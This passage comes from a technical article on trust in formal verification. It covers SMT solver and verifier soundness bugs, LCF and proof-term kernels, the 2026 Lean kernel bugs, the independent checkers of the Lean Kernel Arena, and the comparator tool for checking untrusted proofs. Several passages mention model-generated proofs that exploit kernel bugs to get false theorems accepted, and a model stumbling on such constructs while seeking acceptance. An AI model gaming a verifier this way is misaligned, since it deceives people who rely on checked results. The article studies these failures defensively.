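Z3's answers were correct in all of these cases, so a perfect solver would not have prevented the false proofs. Each query includes the program's definitions, and if these contradict each other, the query is unsatisfiable whether the postcondition is true or false. The bug in the tactic takes effect before the query reaches Z3. Philipp's tools can check Z3's reasoning and the last step of Verus's translation, and both checks pass on these false proofs.

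Soundness bugs in front ends could do harm in practice. Few programmers would write a type like Bad by accident, but a model that tries many ways to get a proof accepted may stumble on constructs that people have no reason to write. The array without a length caused an error as soon as someone tried to compile it, but the Verus bugs affect proof functions, which Verus erases before compilation. No compiler error or failed test would reveal that one of these functions had proved something false.

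### Wrong answers from solvers

Solvers are easier to fuzz than verifiers because many solvers read the same input format, so a tester can give several of them the same formula and compare the results. If one returns "satisfiable" and another returns "unsatisfiable", the tester can get a model from the first and substitute its values into the formula. If those values make the formula true, the "unsatisfiable" result was wrong.

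Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere published work on fuzzing SMT solvers in 2009, and several larger campaigns followed around 2020. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), Mansur, Christakis and colleagues altered existing formulas and found 29 critical bugs in seven solvers. The fuzzer in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) replaced operators in existing formulas with others of a suitable type, and found soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5.

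Soundness bugs in SMT solvers have had many different causes. Z3 lacked an axiom about converting integers to strings and mishandled the operator for stating that several values all differ. CVC4 simplified square roots incorrectly and had a wrong rule for the sizes of sets. It also reused a variable during a simplification, much like the renaming mistake that can make a front end's verification conditions wrong. Philipp notes that Z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs.

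*Once4All* (2025) describes a fuzzer that used GPT-4 to summarize the documentation of each solver theory and write programs that generate formulas for it. The fuzzer then took formulas that had triggered bugs and replaced parts of them with newly generated ones. It produced about ten million test cases. The researchers reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and the developers confirmed 43 of them. Of the 45 reported, 35 were crashes and six were wrong models for satisfiable formulas. The other four were soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5.

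Even a count of four wrong-answer bugs may overstate the danger to verifiers, because *Once4All* counts wrong "satisfiable" answers as well as wrong "unsatisfiable" ones. A wrong "satisfiable" would only make a verifier reject a correct program. Most of the 43 confirmed bugs also existed only in development versions of the solvers, so a verifier that uses an official release would have avoided them. However, three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

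Solvers may have become much safer between 2020 and 2025, but we can't conclude this from the campaigns, which tested different sets of solvers with different methods. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) observes that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends both on how good the fuzzer is and on how reliable the tool already is, including how many bugs earlier fuzzing has helped remove. The campaigns also left much of the code untested. In the *Once4All* evaluation, which ran its own fuzzer and six others for 24 hours each, most runs reached less than half of the solvers' code.

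In November 2026, Philipp reported new wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from Z3 and from Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers that specialize in bit-vectors (integers with a fixed number of bits). He had compared the three solvers' answers with those of cvc5, with exhaustive enumeration and with his own verified checkers.

The most serious bug is in Z3's built-in theory of finite sets, because it occurs with the default settings. Z3 wrongly reports that some formulas about the size of a set's union with itself are unsatisfiable. The bug was present in every version that Philipp tried, from 5.1.0 to a build that already included fixes for other soundness bugs in the same theory. Verus never uses this theory in its queries, so the bug can't affect its verdicts. Dafny defines sets with its own axioms, so ordinary Dafny programs probably can't trigger the bug either. Z3 also gave wrong answers about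 integer division, but only under non-default options that Verus doesn't set.

The bug in Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 affects formulas that define several names at once. The standard input format doesn't allow these definitions to refer to each other, but both solvers did. When a new name matched an existing one, they could solve a different formula from the one in the file. Verus sends its queries to Z3, which doesn't have this bug.

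The Z3 cases lacked a check of the reasoning behind the answer, which a certificate would allow. For Boolector and Bitwuzla, a certificate would help only if its checker also read the original formula independently, since a solver can reason correctly about a formula it has misread.

None of the wrong answers that Philipp found in SMT solvers could affect the 3,726 Verus queries in his study. This is good evidence about those bugs, but the parts of a solver that verifiers use may still contain others. One of the CVC4 bugs from 2020 made the solver, in its default mode, wrongly report "unsatisfiable" for a formula with uninterpreted functions, which are constrained only by the axioms given to the solver. Dafny's Length and Drop are examples of such functions. A similar bug in Z3 would affect a part of the solver that Dafny relies on constantly.

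Philipp reported the Z3 bugs on 18 November 2026. The maintainers closed all three reports within three days, two of them with a fix. Bitwuzla 0.10.0 fixes the problem with names. Boolector's developers have archived the project, so its version of the bug will probably remain.

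## How a small kernel checks every proof

Robin Milner, who invented the kernel design, began with much the same approach as Dafny and Verus. Gordon (2015) recounts in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* that Milner wrote an automatic prover at Swansea University and generated verification conditions from programs, but the prover was very slow to prove them. At Stanford in the early 1970s, Milner therefore built an interactive system called LCF, in which the user gives commands that break a goal into smaller goals. The set of commands was fixed, and the user had to trust the code behind each one. LCF also kept every proof in memory, and a large proof could fill the machine's roughly 1 MB.

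Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, let users program their own commands without having to trust them, and it didn't store proofs. HOL Light and Isabelle still work this way.

### Theorems that only the kernel can make

HOL Light is a program in OCaml, a descendant of the language ML that Milner designed for Edinburgh LCF. It represents theorems with a data type called thm. The kernel's source code, in Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012), shows that a thm is just a list of assumptions and a conclusion. But the type is abstract, which means that OCaml lets code outside the kernel take a theorem apart but refuses to compile any that tries to put one together. Outside code can get a theorem only by calling one of the kernel's functions. Harrison, in *HOL Light*, lists ten that carry out inference rules, including these three:

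| Rule | Input | Resulting theorem |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | any term t | t = t |
| MK_COMB | theorems f = g and x = y | f(x) = g(y) |
| EQ_MP | theorems p = q and p | q |

Any assumptions of the input theorems carry over to the result.

These three rules are enough to turn a theorem s = t into t = s. HOL Light treats s = t as shorthand for a function, (=), applied first to s and then to t. The derivation is:

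```
1.  s = t                 given
2.  (=) = (=)             REFL
3.  (=) s = (=) t         MK_COMB on 2 and 1
4.  s = s                 REFL
5.  (s = s) = (t = s)     MK_COMB on 3 and 4
6.  t = s                 EQ_MP on 5 and 4
```

A user can put these steps into an OCaml function and call it like any other rule. If the user mistakenly writes the last step to give EQ_MP the theorem t = t instead of s = s, EQ_MP compares the theorem with the left side of line 5 and raises an exception because they differ. The function then fails without producing a theorem.

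HOL Light's large automatic procedures are also functions of this kind. Harrison's procedure for real arithmetic is several dozen pages of code, none of which is in the trusted base, because the procedure has to call the kernel for every step. Harrison notes that a bug could also make a procedure return a true theorem other than the one the user wanted, so it is worth comparing the result with the goal.

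Milner's tactics work backwards from a goal. A tactic returns a list of subgoals together with a function that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For example, an induction tactic splits a claim about all natural numbers into a claim about 0 and a step from n to n + 1. If a faulty tactic left out the claim about 0, the user could prove the remaining subgoal, but the function would fail because it would lack a theorem that the kernel's rules require. The same protection applies if an SMT solver or a language model chooses the steps.

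Anyone can write a false claim such as 2 + 2 = 5 as a term in HOL Light. *HOL Light Tutorial* (Harrison and Lee, 2025) applies the rule ASSUME to this term, which produces the true and harmless theorem that 2 + 2 = 5 follows from the assumption 2 + 2 = 5. But even this very small kernel contains a way to bypass verification, a function called new_axiom that turns any boolean term, including this one, into a theorem with no assumptions. The kernel keeps a list of all added axioms, so someone who receives a proof can look for unexpected ones.

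The design also relies on OCaml. A HOL Light proof script is itself an OCaml program that runs alongside the kernel, so a script that got around OCaml's type checker could create a thm without calling the kernel. This matters more for scripts from strangers and models than for one's own.

Paulson quotes Gordon, who compared a prover that discards its proofs to a lecturer at a small blackboard erasing the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. HOL Light has an optional extension by Steven Obua that records the proof steps and writes them to a file for a separate checker, but it isn't part of ordinary use.

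### Proofs as terms

According to Gordon, the developers of Rocq's ancestor built it on the code of Milner's Edinburgh LCF but changed the tactics to produce a representation of the proof instead of a theorem. Tactics in Rocq and Lean both work this way today.

In these systems, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. To check a proof, the kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the statement. So the kernel is a type checker, much like the part of a compiler that rejects code that adds a number to a list.

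Here is a proof term, in simplified Lean notation, for the same fact as before, that s = t implies t = s:

```
fun (h : s = t) => subst (fun x => x = s) h (refl s)
```

It uses two existing proofs. For any a, refl a proves a = a. The other, subst, takes a property P, a proof of a = b and a proof of P(a), and returns a proof of P(b). In this case P is the property of being equal to s. The kernel checks the term as follows:

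1. The variable h has type s = t, so a is s and b is t.
2. The last argument must therefore have type P(s). Substituting s for x in the definition of P gives s = s.
3. The term refl s does have type s = s, so the kernel accepts it as the last argument.
4. The result has type P(t), which is t = s.
5. The whole term is a function from proofs of s = t to proofs of t = s, as the statement requires.

If a model had written refl t by mistake, the term's type would be t = t, and the kernel would reject it at step 3.

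*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a core language with only six kinds of term: variables, constants, functions, applications of functions, function types (which also express "for all") and universes, which are the types of types. The hard part is deciding when two types are the same, a relation called definitional equality. At step 2, the kernel had to evaluate P(s) before it could compare it with s = s. Such checks can take any amount of computation. For example, refl 4 is a complete proof of 2 + 2 = 4. Its type is 4 = 4, and the kernel evaluates 2 + 2 to see that the two statements agree.

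The proof term records the full proof, so an independent program can recheck it, as the de Bruijn criterion requires. Lean's developers say independent rechecking is more important than ever now that AI systems produce very large proofs. On Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's forum, Joachim Breitner described the checker's job as deciding whether the proof in a text file is good or bad. The recipient can check such a file without running the program that found the proof, though someone has to run that program to produce the file.

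Several independent checkers can handle real libraries. In 2024, Carneiro's checker, written in Lean, could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. In January 2026, a forum member noted that nanoda, a checker written in Rust, was almost twice as fast as the official kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in Lean 4.35.0 that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, with an option to use four additional kernels.

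### What the kernels contain

The two designs don't by themselves settle how much mathematics goes into the kernel, but in practice the systems with proof terms put in much more:

| | HOL Light | Isabelle/HOL | Rocq | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the kernel produces or checks | theorems of a protected type | theorems of a protected type | proof terms | proof terms |
| Data types such as lists and trees | outside the kernel | outside the kernel | in the kernel | in the kernel |
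| Recursive functions | outside the kernel | outside the kernel | in the kernel, with a termination checker | only a basic form in the kernel |
| Record of the proof | optional | not by default | yes | yes |

Besides its ten rules, HOL Light has three mathematical axioms. The first is a form of the principle that two functions are equal if they always give the same results. The second allows one to choose an element that satisfies a property if any element does, and the third is that an infinite type exists. HOL Light defines "and", "or", "not" and "for all" in terms of equality, and it has one rule for defining constants and one for defining types.

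HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation. Its only rule for applying a function, BETA, covers the case where the argument is the function's own variable. To apply the function x ↦ x + 1 to the number 2, one first uses BETA to get (x ↦ x + 1)(x) = x + 1. Another rule, INST, then replaces the free x with 2 and gives (x ↦ x + 1)(2) = 2 + 1. Proving that 2 + 1 = 3 takes further theorems about binary digits. Lean's kernel would do all this while comparing two types.

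Isabelle's kernel also follows the LCF design, as Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel explain in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, but it is more general. It implements a small logic for describing other logics, to which Isabelle/HOL adds a higher-order logic close to HOL Light's.

A kernel must reject some recursive definitions. If it accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1, one could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. HOL Light's kernel prevents this without a termination check. It accepts a definition c = t only if t has no free variables, and here t would contain f, which counts as a free variable because it hasn't been defined yet. To define the factorial function, code outside the kernel must first prove that a function with the right properties exists and then name it.

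Rocq's kernel accepts recursive definitions directly, so it includes a trusted termination checker. Lean's kernel gives each data type a recursor, a built-in form of recursion that always terminates. The recursor for natural numbers takes a value for 0 and a rule for getting from n to n + 1. For the factorial function, the value is 1 and the rule multiplies the previous result by n + 1. Code outside Lean's kernel translates other recursive functions into recursors, and a mistake in this translation can't make a false theorem pass.

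Lean and Rocq let users declare a data type by listing the ways to build its values, so the kernel must reject self-contradictory declarations such as the type Bad that got past Verus's positivity check. In HOL Light, a new type is always a copy of some non-empty part of an existing type. A user couldn't prove that such a type has, like Bad, a separate value for every function from the type to true or false, because any type has more such functions than values (Cantor's theorem). HOL Light's kernel therefore needs no positivity check.

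When Lean's developers rewrote it for version 4, they added several features to the kernel, mostly for speed. These include built-in arithmetic on large numbers and nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history, but that these additions introduced some in Lean 4. An earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent also no longer applied directly.

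### Should the kernel contain so much?

After a kernel bug led Lean to accept a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson (2026) argued that July, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, that Lean and Rocq build in too much. He likens putting recursion and data types into a kernel to postulating what we want, which Bertrand Russell wrote in 1919 has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". He prefers to construct them from a few basic axioms, as HOL Light and Isabelle do. He admits that this is laborious, but mistakes in the construction can't lead to contradictions.

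Paulson also blames stored proofs, because only the systems that store them seem to need everything in the kernel. Stored proofs are meant to let an independent checker catch errors that a proof assistant's own kernel misses, but he knew of no case in which one had, and nanoda had accepted the Collatz proof as well. For soundness he recommends HOL Light, the related system HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

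A Hacker News commenter on his post explained that stored proofs and large kernels tend to go together because a stored proof has to be reasonably small. Suppose a proof depends on a computation with a million steps. HOL Light can carry out each step as an inference and then discard it, which takes time but little memory. A stored proof would have to include all million steps, unless the checker can repeat the computation itself. The kernels of Rocq and Lean can do this, so the proof need only state which computation to run. Another Hacker News commenter pointed to the work of Georges Gonthier, whose Rocq proof of the four colour theorem relies on this kind of computation.

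This is a good reason to have an evaluator in the kernel, but it doesn't show that large proofs require one. As Gordon notes, HOL Light and Isabelle together checked Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, which a panel of 12 referees had found too complex to check fully. The project finished in 2014. A prover with a small kernel can also evaluate a function F on an input x by starting from the theorem F(x) = F(x) and rewriting the right side with equations it has already proved. This is slower than using a built-in evaluator. Gordon writes that procedures that go through the kernel are usually harder to program and sometimes perform poorly, and that people had argued for at least 20 years about whether the added assurance is worth it.

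The commenters' second reason for large kernels was that users of Rocq and Lean want functions they can run as well as reason about. But one commenter replied that Isabelle can also export a program from its definitions, without storing any proofs.

Lean's developers dispute how much of a burden stored proofs are. Their kernel stores repeated parts of a term only once, and Lean usually doesn't load the proofs of theorems in imported files. De Moura reports that one of the new kernels, con-leche, checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But he also says that the current method of external checking doesn't scale to the largest projects. One has over 50 million lines, about four times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. Lean's developers are therefore working on more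 compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

Paulson's argument is stronger against large kernels than against stored proofs. HOL Light's recording extension shows that a prover with a small kernel can still store proofs for other people to check, although the files will be longer. It is less clear how much could move out of Lean's kernel without making proofs too long or too slow to check. Paulson isn't sure why systems like Lean don't build recursion from something simpler, and guesses that the reason is technical. De Moura writes that Arthur Adjedj is now working on simpler kernels for Lean.

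## Bugs in kernels and the use of several checkers

The bug behind the false Collatz refutation was one of many that people found in proof checkers in 2026, mostly with the help of AI models. Some were in kernels and some in independent checkers, and occasionally both had the same mistake.

The usual way to demonstrate a soundness bug is to prove False, a statement that has no valid proof. Stérin, using Claude Opus 4.6 and with help from the Rocq team, found seven proofs of False in Rocq. Stérin also found two bugs in the Lean checker nanoda. Experts had used Rocq for more than 30 years without finding these seven proofs. Ordinary use is probably a weak test of a kernel, because honest users have little reason to write the odd definitions that reveal its bugs.

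### Two Lean bugs in July

Patrick Hulin found issue #14484 in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel didn't check that the value of an opaque definition (one that Lean doesn't unfold when it compares terms) contained no free variables. In the earlier proof term for "s = t implies t = s", the variable h stands for a proof of s = t, and "fun" makes h an assumption of the theorem. A free variable has no such "fun", so if its type is a false statement, the variable counts as a proof of that statement, but the assumption doesn't appear in the finished theorem.

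Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), exploiting the bug requires a malicious metaprogram. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can build definitions and proofs. The malicious one would have to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

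Issue #14576, the Collatz bug, was more serious. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

The bug concerned nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. To handle the list, the kernel generates an auxiliary type for "list of trees" and checks that instead. But the container type can also take an argument that its definition never uses. Such an argument doesn't appear in the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it, and it could be a term that makes no sense. Lean normally checks these arguments before a definition reaches the kernel, so exploiting the bug required a metaprogram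 that sent the definition to the kernel directly.

nanoda did check the argument. However, week-old copies of nanoda had an unrelated bug involving projections, which are terms that take one component out of a structure, such as the first element of a pair. A projection names the type of structure it expects, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's file combined the two bugs. In the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, it had a projection applied to a value of the wrong type, and the old nanoda inspected this projection and accepted it.

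Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. De Moura says that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for data types is a port of the official code. Anyone who ran the three checkers on 25 July with a slightly outdated nanoda would probably have seen all three accept a false theorem.

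A person reading the file would have been harder to deceive. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug? A wager*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Kumar had used the proof to publicize his company, which relies on Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that he co-wrote. The post includes a bet that within a year a false proof will survive review by both people and AI models.

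### More bugs in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported a kernel bug that the company's internal models had helped to find. Lean's kernel sometimes fails to detect that two terms are definitionally equal. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities, it would accept the third, which it had previously rejected. The new answer was correct, but the kernel's results now depended on the order of its checks. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits that used this to give a data type a recursor whose type didn't match the way it computed, and then derived False.

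Another bug, #14807, involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel is meant to forbid such extraction. Otherwise, one could prove that a number exists using 0, prove it again using 1, extract the number from each proof and conclude that 0 = 1. But when the kernel couldn't evaluate a type far enough to determine whether the type was a statement, it treated the type as a non-statement and allowed the extraction. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

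The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also lists a bug in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. Lean counts how many places use each object, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory this count could overflow. The kernel could then read memory that Lean had already released, and an attacker could extend this into a proof of False. Older versions of GMP, Lean's library for large numbers, also had bugs, and the developers had been shipping one of those versions with some Linux releases of Lean. The runtime and GMP are both part of the trusted base, even though they are outside the kernel.

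| Bug | What went wrong | Fix released | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14484 | free variables in opaque definitions | 22 July | not affected |
| #14576 | unchecked arguments in nested types | 28 July | old version accepted the Collatz file |
| #14806 | verdicts depended on earlier checks | 21 August | rejects both exploits |
| #14807 | data extracted from proofs | 21 August | accepted the false proof |
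| #14838 | memory corruption in the runtime | 21 August | not affected |

By July, Paulson hadn't seen an independent checker catch a kernel's error. The two OpenAI exploits come close to being examples. Their makers already knew the proofs were false, so nanoda didn't discover anything, but if someone had received either file as a genuine proof, running nanoda would have exposed it.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

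According to Lean's manual, the editor's approval marks are enough for the everyday work of honest authors. The manual recommends stronger checks for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones.

The simplest of these is the command that lists a theorem's axioms. The list reveals missing proofs. It also reveals native evaluation, which external checkers can't recheck, because native evaluation adds an axiom with "native" in its name. The list can change even when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two of Lean's standard axioms under version 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, because the newer version's library proves a fact about equality differently. Such a change is harmless, but an unfamiliar axiom can make the theorem worthless.

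The axiom list doesn't show whether the kernel checked every proof. Lean lets metaprograms use low-level functions that can add a theorem without checking it. *AXLE* (2026), a paper about a cloud service for Lean proofs, describes a file that switches off kernel checking and adds a supposed proof of False. The service's verification function accepts the file because it assumes that everything in a project has been through the kernel. The file is rejected by lean4checker, a tool that takes the definitions and proofs Lean stored when it built the project and replays them through the kernel from a clean start.

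lean4checker protects against skipped checks, but it uses the same kernel, so it repeats that kernel's mistakes. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a forum thread, Jason Rute points out that it also doesn't check axioms or notice if someone has deleted the theorem that they were supposed to prove. The manual adds a more basic problem. To build a Lean project is to run its author's code, and a malicious author's code could compromise the computer and every later check on it.

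For malicious proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. The recipient writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The recipient must trust this file and everything it imports.
2. The author or model submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which is meant to keep the author's code away from the rest of the computer.
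4. It exports the proof as a text file and takes this file out of the sandbox. The remaining checks run none of the author's code.
5. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement depends on, matches the challenge. This catches an author who redefines a symbol to make the theorem easier.
6. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that every chosen kernel accepts it. In "paranoid" mode, it uses several independently written kernels.

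comparator would have stopped #14484. That exploit worked by interfering with a kernel in the same process, and comparator's kernels run elsewhere and see only the exported file. It didn't stop #14576. There the exported file itself contained the bad definition, so the official kernel would make the same mistake again when it read the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

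The export step enlarges the trusted base a little, since a bug in the code that reads the exported file could change what a theorem means. These files are also too long to read. One user on Breitner's thread exported a one-line library proof about addition, and the file, including the definitions the proof needed, came to 572 lines.

comparator protects only people who run it. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. By 12 November nobody had systematically run the tests that the post recommends for AI-generated code. OpenAI's papers may well be correct, but the fact that they include Lean code is weaker evidence than many readers would assume.

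### Kernels with proofs of correctness

One response to kernel bugs is to prove that a kernel has none. Lean now includes con-leche, a kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type corresponds to a set and each term to an element of its type's set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

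The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

There is also some circularity, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a bad proof, and a model wrote the proof. This seems a small worry, because con-leche's own Lean project is one of the tests in a public comparison of checkers, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept it.

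The proof also doesn't cover the Lean compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a running program. To guard against bugs there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely. This argument relies on Aeneas to represent the Rust code correctly.

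lean4lean illustrates both the value of such proofs and the danger of leaving them unfinished. Its verification exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel by 2024, as Carneiro reported. But the proof didn't yet cover data types when Kumar published his file, and lean4lean's code for data types contained #14576. De Moura thinks that completing the proof would have revealed the bug.

Rocq and HOL Light also have verified counterparts. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* describes a verified type checker for Rocq's core language, built in a project now called MetaRocq. This work revealed that the official checker rejected some valid terms, which Rocq's developers fixed in version 8.14. The proof for Candle, HOL Light's counterpart, covers the machine code that runs, whereas con-leche's covers only the source code.

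### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, the public comparison of checkers, in January 2026. It had five checkers by late February and 36 by late November, including some in COBOL, TeX and assembly language. Each checker receives 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones as exported files, and may decline those that use features it doesn't support. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept none of the invalid proofs and nine accept at least one. These are the results for the kernels that come with Lean:

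| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs declined | Valid proofs rejected | Valid proofs declined | Minutes to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (4.35.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 |
| nanoda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 |
| con-leche | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 17.0 |
| con-ron | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9.6 |
| lean4lean | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 |

The arena calculates the times from instruction counts, so they don't reflect the use of several processor cores. The fastest checker, nano-lean, takes about one minute and gives the expected answer on every test.

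lean4lean's wrong rejections can't make a false statement count as proved, but they are a nuisance. One of them is a 1.5 GB proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche all accept. If a recipient requires unanimous acceptance, somebody has to investigate each such disagreement.

A perfect score mainly shows that a checker avoids known mistakes, because the arena's organizers turn bugs into tests after people find them. For example, the arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* is an invalid proof based on #14576 that Lean 4.28.0's official kernel accepts and the current one rejects. The scores also don't always show that a checker rejected a proof for the right reason. According to the arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the arena can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct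 answer.

### What agreement between checkers shows

Several checkers accept the same false proof only if each of them makes a mistake on it. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that a proof wasn't accepted because of a bug in one checker, a compiler bug or corrupted memory. It is weaker evidence if someone may have searched for a file that all of them wrongly accept. Kumar's file, for example, got past two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each.

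Counting checkers can also exaggerate how independent they are. The arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified version of nanoda, so the two probably share many bugs. *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, also from the arena, describes a kernel written entirely by an AI agent, Claude Code, as sound by construction, but the kernel accepts two of the invalid proofs. If models write more of these kernels, even separately written ones may have mistakes similar to each other's, or to those of the existing kernels that the models learned from.

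In the arena's results, nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and six of them accept the same one, a test of how proofs interact with nested data types. The names of two pairs among the six suggest shared code, but the six are written in five programming languages. Writing a checker in a different language protects against compiler bugs but does little to prevent errors caused by misunderstanding a difficult rule.

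Lean's rules are easy to misunderstand partly because the official kernel is their main specification. Breitner wrote in January that he had "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". A checker written to match the kernel in an obscure case may reproduce a bug. The arena therefore sets no expected answer for some corner cases, and checkers disagree about many of them.

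Trusting even a perfect checker means assuming that Lean's logic is sound. Earlier work showed that this logic is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets too large for ordinary set theory to prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a closer connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in the extended set theory. Most mathematicians would accept the assumption that Lean's logic is sound, and it seems a far smaller risk than a programming mistake.

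People can also misdescribe a theorem whose proof every checker correctly accepts. The website Artificial Wasteland rechecked the 26 Lean files behind its pages, and six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on those pages claimed more than the files proved.

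## Computation inside proofs

Some theorems depend on calculations too long to write out as proof steps. In these cases, users of proof assistants often run a program and use its answer in the proof. Whatever ran the program may then become part of the trusted base.

### One evaluation in place of many steps

Reflection means proving a decision procedure correct inside a prover and then running it in place of a long proof. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives an example that involves a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a solution. The formula consists of six clauses, and a solution must make all of them true:

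```
1.  x or y or z
2.  x or y or not z
3.  x or not y
4.  not x or y
5.  not x or not y or z
6.  not x or not y or not z
```

There is no solution, and the solver can write a certificate that shows why. Leaving out two lines that only free memory, the certificate is:

```
7.  x or y             from 1 and 2
8.  x                  from 7 and 3
9.  not x or not y     from 5 and 6
10. not x              from 9 and 4
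11. (empty clause)     from 8 and 10
```

If x is false, line 7 requires y to be true and line 3 requires y to be false, so x must be true, which confirms line 8. The empty clause at the end cannot be true, so the formula has no solution.

One could turn each line of the certificate into a proof step for the kernel. Mathlib has a command that does this, but the proof grows with the certificate, and the command runs out of memory on large ones. With reflection, one instead writes a program check(F, C) that returns "true" if C is a valid certificate for the formula F, and proves a theorem about it once:

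for every F and C, if check(F, C) = true, then F has no solution.

For a particular formula F and certificate C, the only remaining step is to prove that check(F, C) = true, which takes one evaluation. The rest of the proof has the same form regardless of the certificate's length.

The certificate appears only in the "if" part of the theorem. A faulty or malicious solver can therefore make the check fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. The code that reads F from a file needs more care, because a misreading would give a true theorem about the wrong formula.

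### Evaluating with the kernel alone

Provers have several ways to establish that check(F, C) = true. They differ in what they add to the trusted base:

| Method | What does the evaluation | Added to the trusted base | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | code outside the kernel, with the kernel checking each step | nothing | none needed |
| decide (Lean) | the kernel's ordinary evaluator | nothing | none needed |
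| vm_compute (Rocq) | a bytecode interpreter | the interpreter and the translation to bytecode | none |
| native_compute (Rocq) | compiled OCaml code | the translation to OCaml and the compilation of its output | none |
| eval (Isabelle) | compiled ML code | the translation to ML and the compilation of its output | an oracle tag |
| native_decide (Lean) | compiled Lean code | Lean's compiler, its runtime and substituted code | an axiom |

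Lean, like HOL Light and Isabelle, has rewriting tactics. *Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025), a thread on Lean's forum, gives a function that finds the first digit of a number by repeatedly dividing by ten. Lean's decide tactic couldn't prove that the first digit of 7654321 is 7, because evaluating this kind of recursion also involves evaluating a termination proof. Mitra proved the result by rewriting, but had to set up rules for the function by hand.

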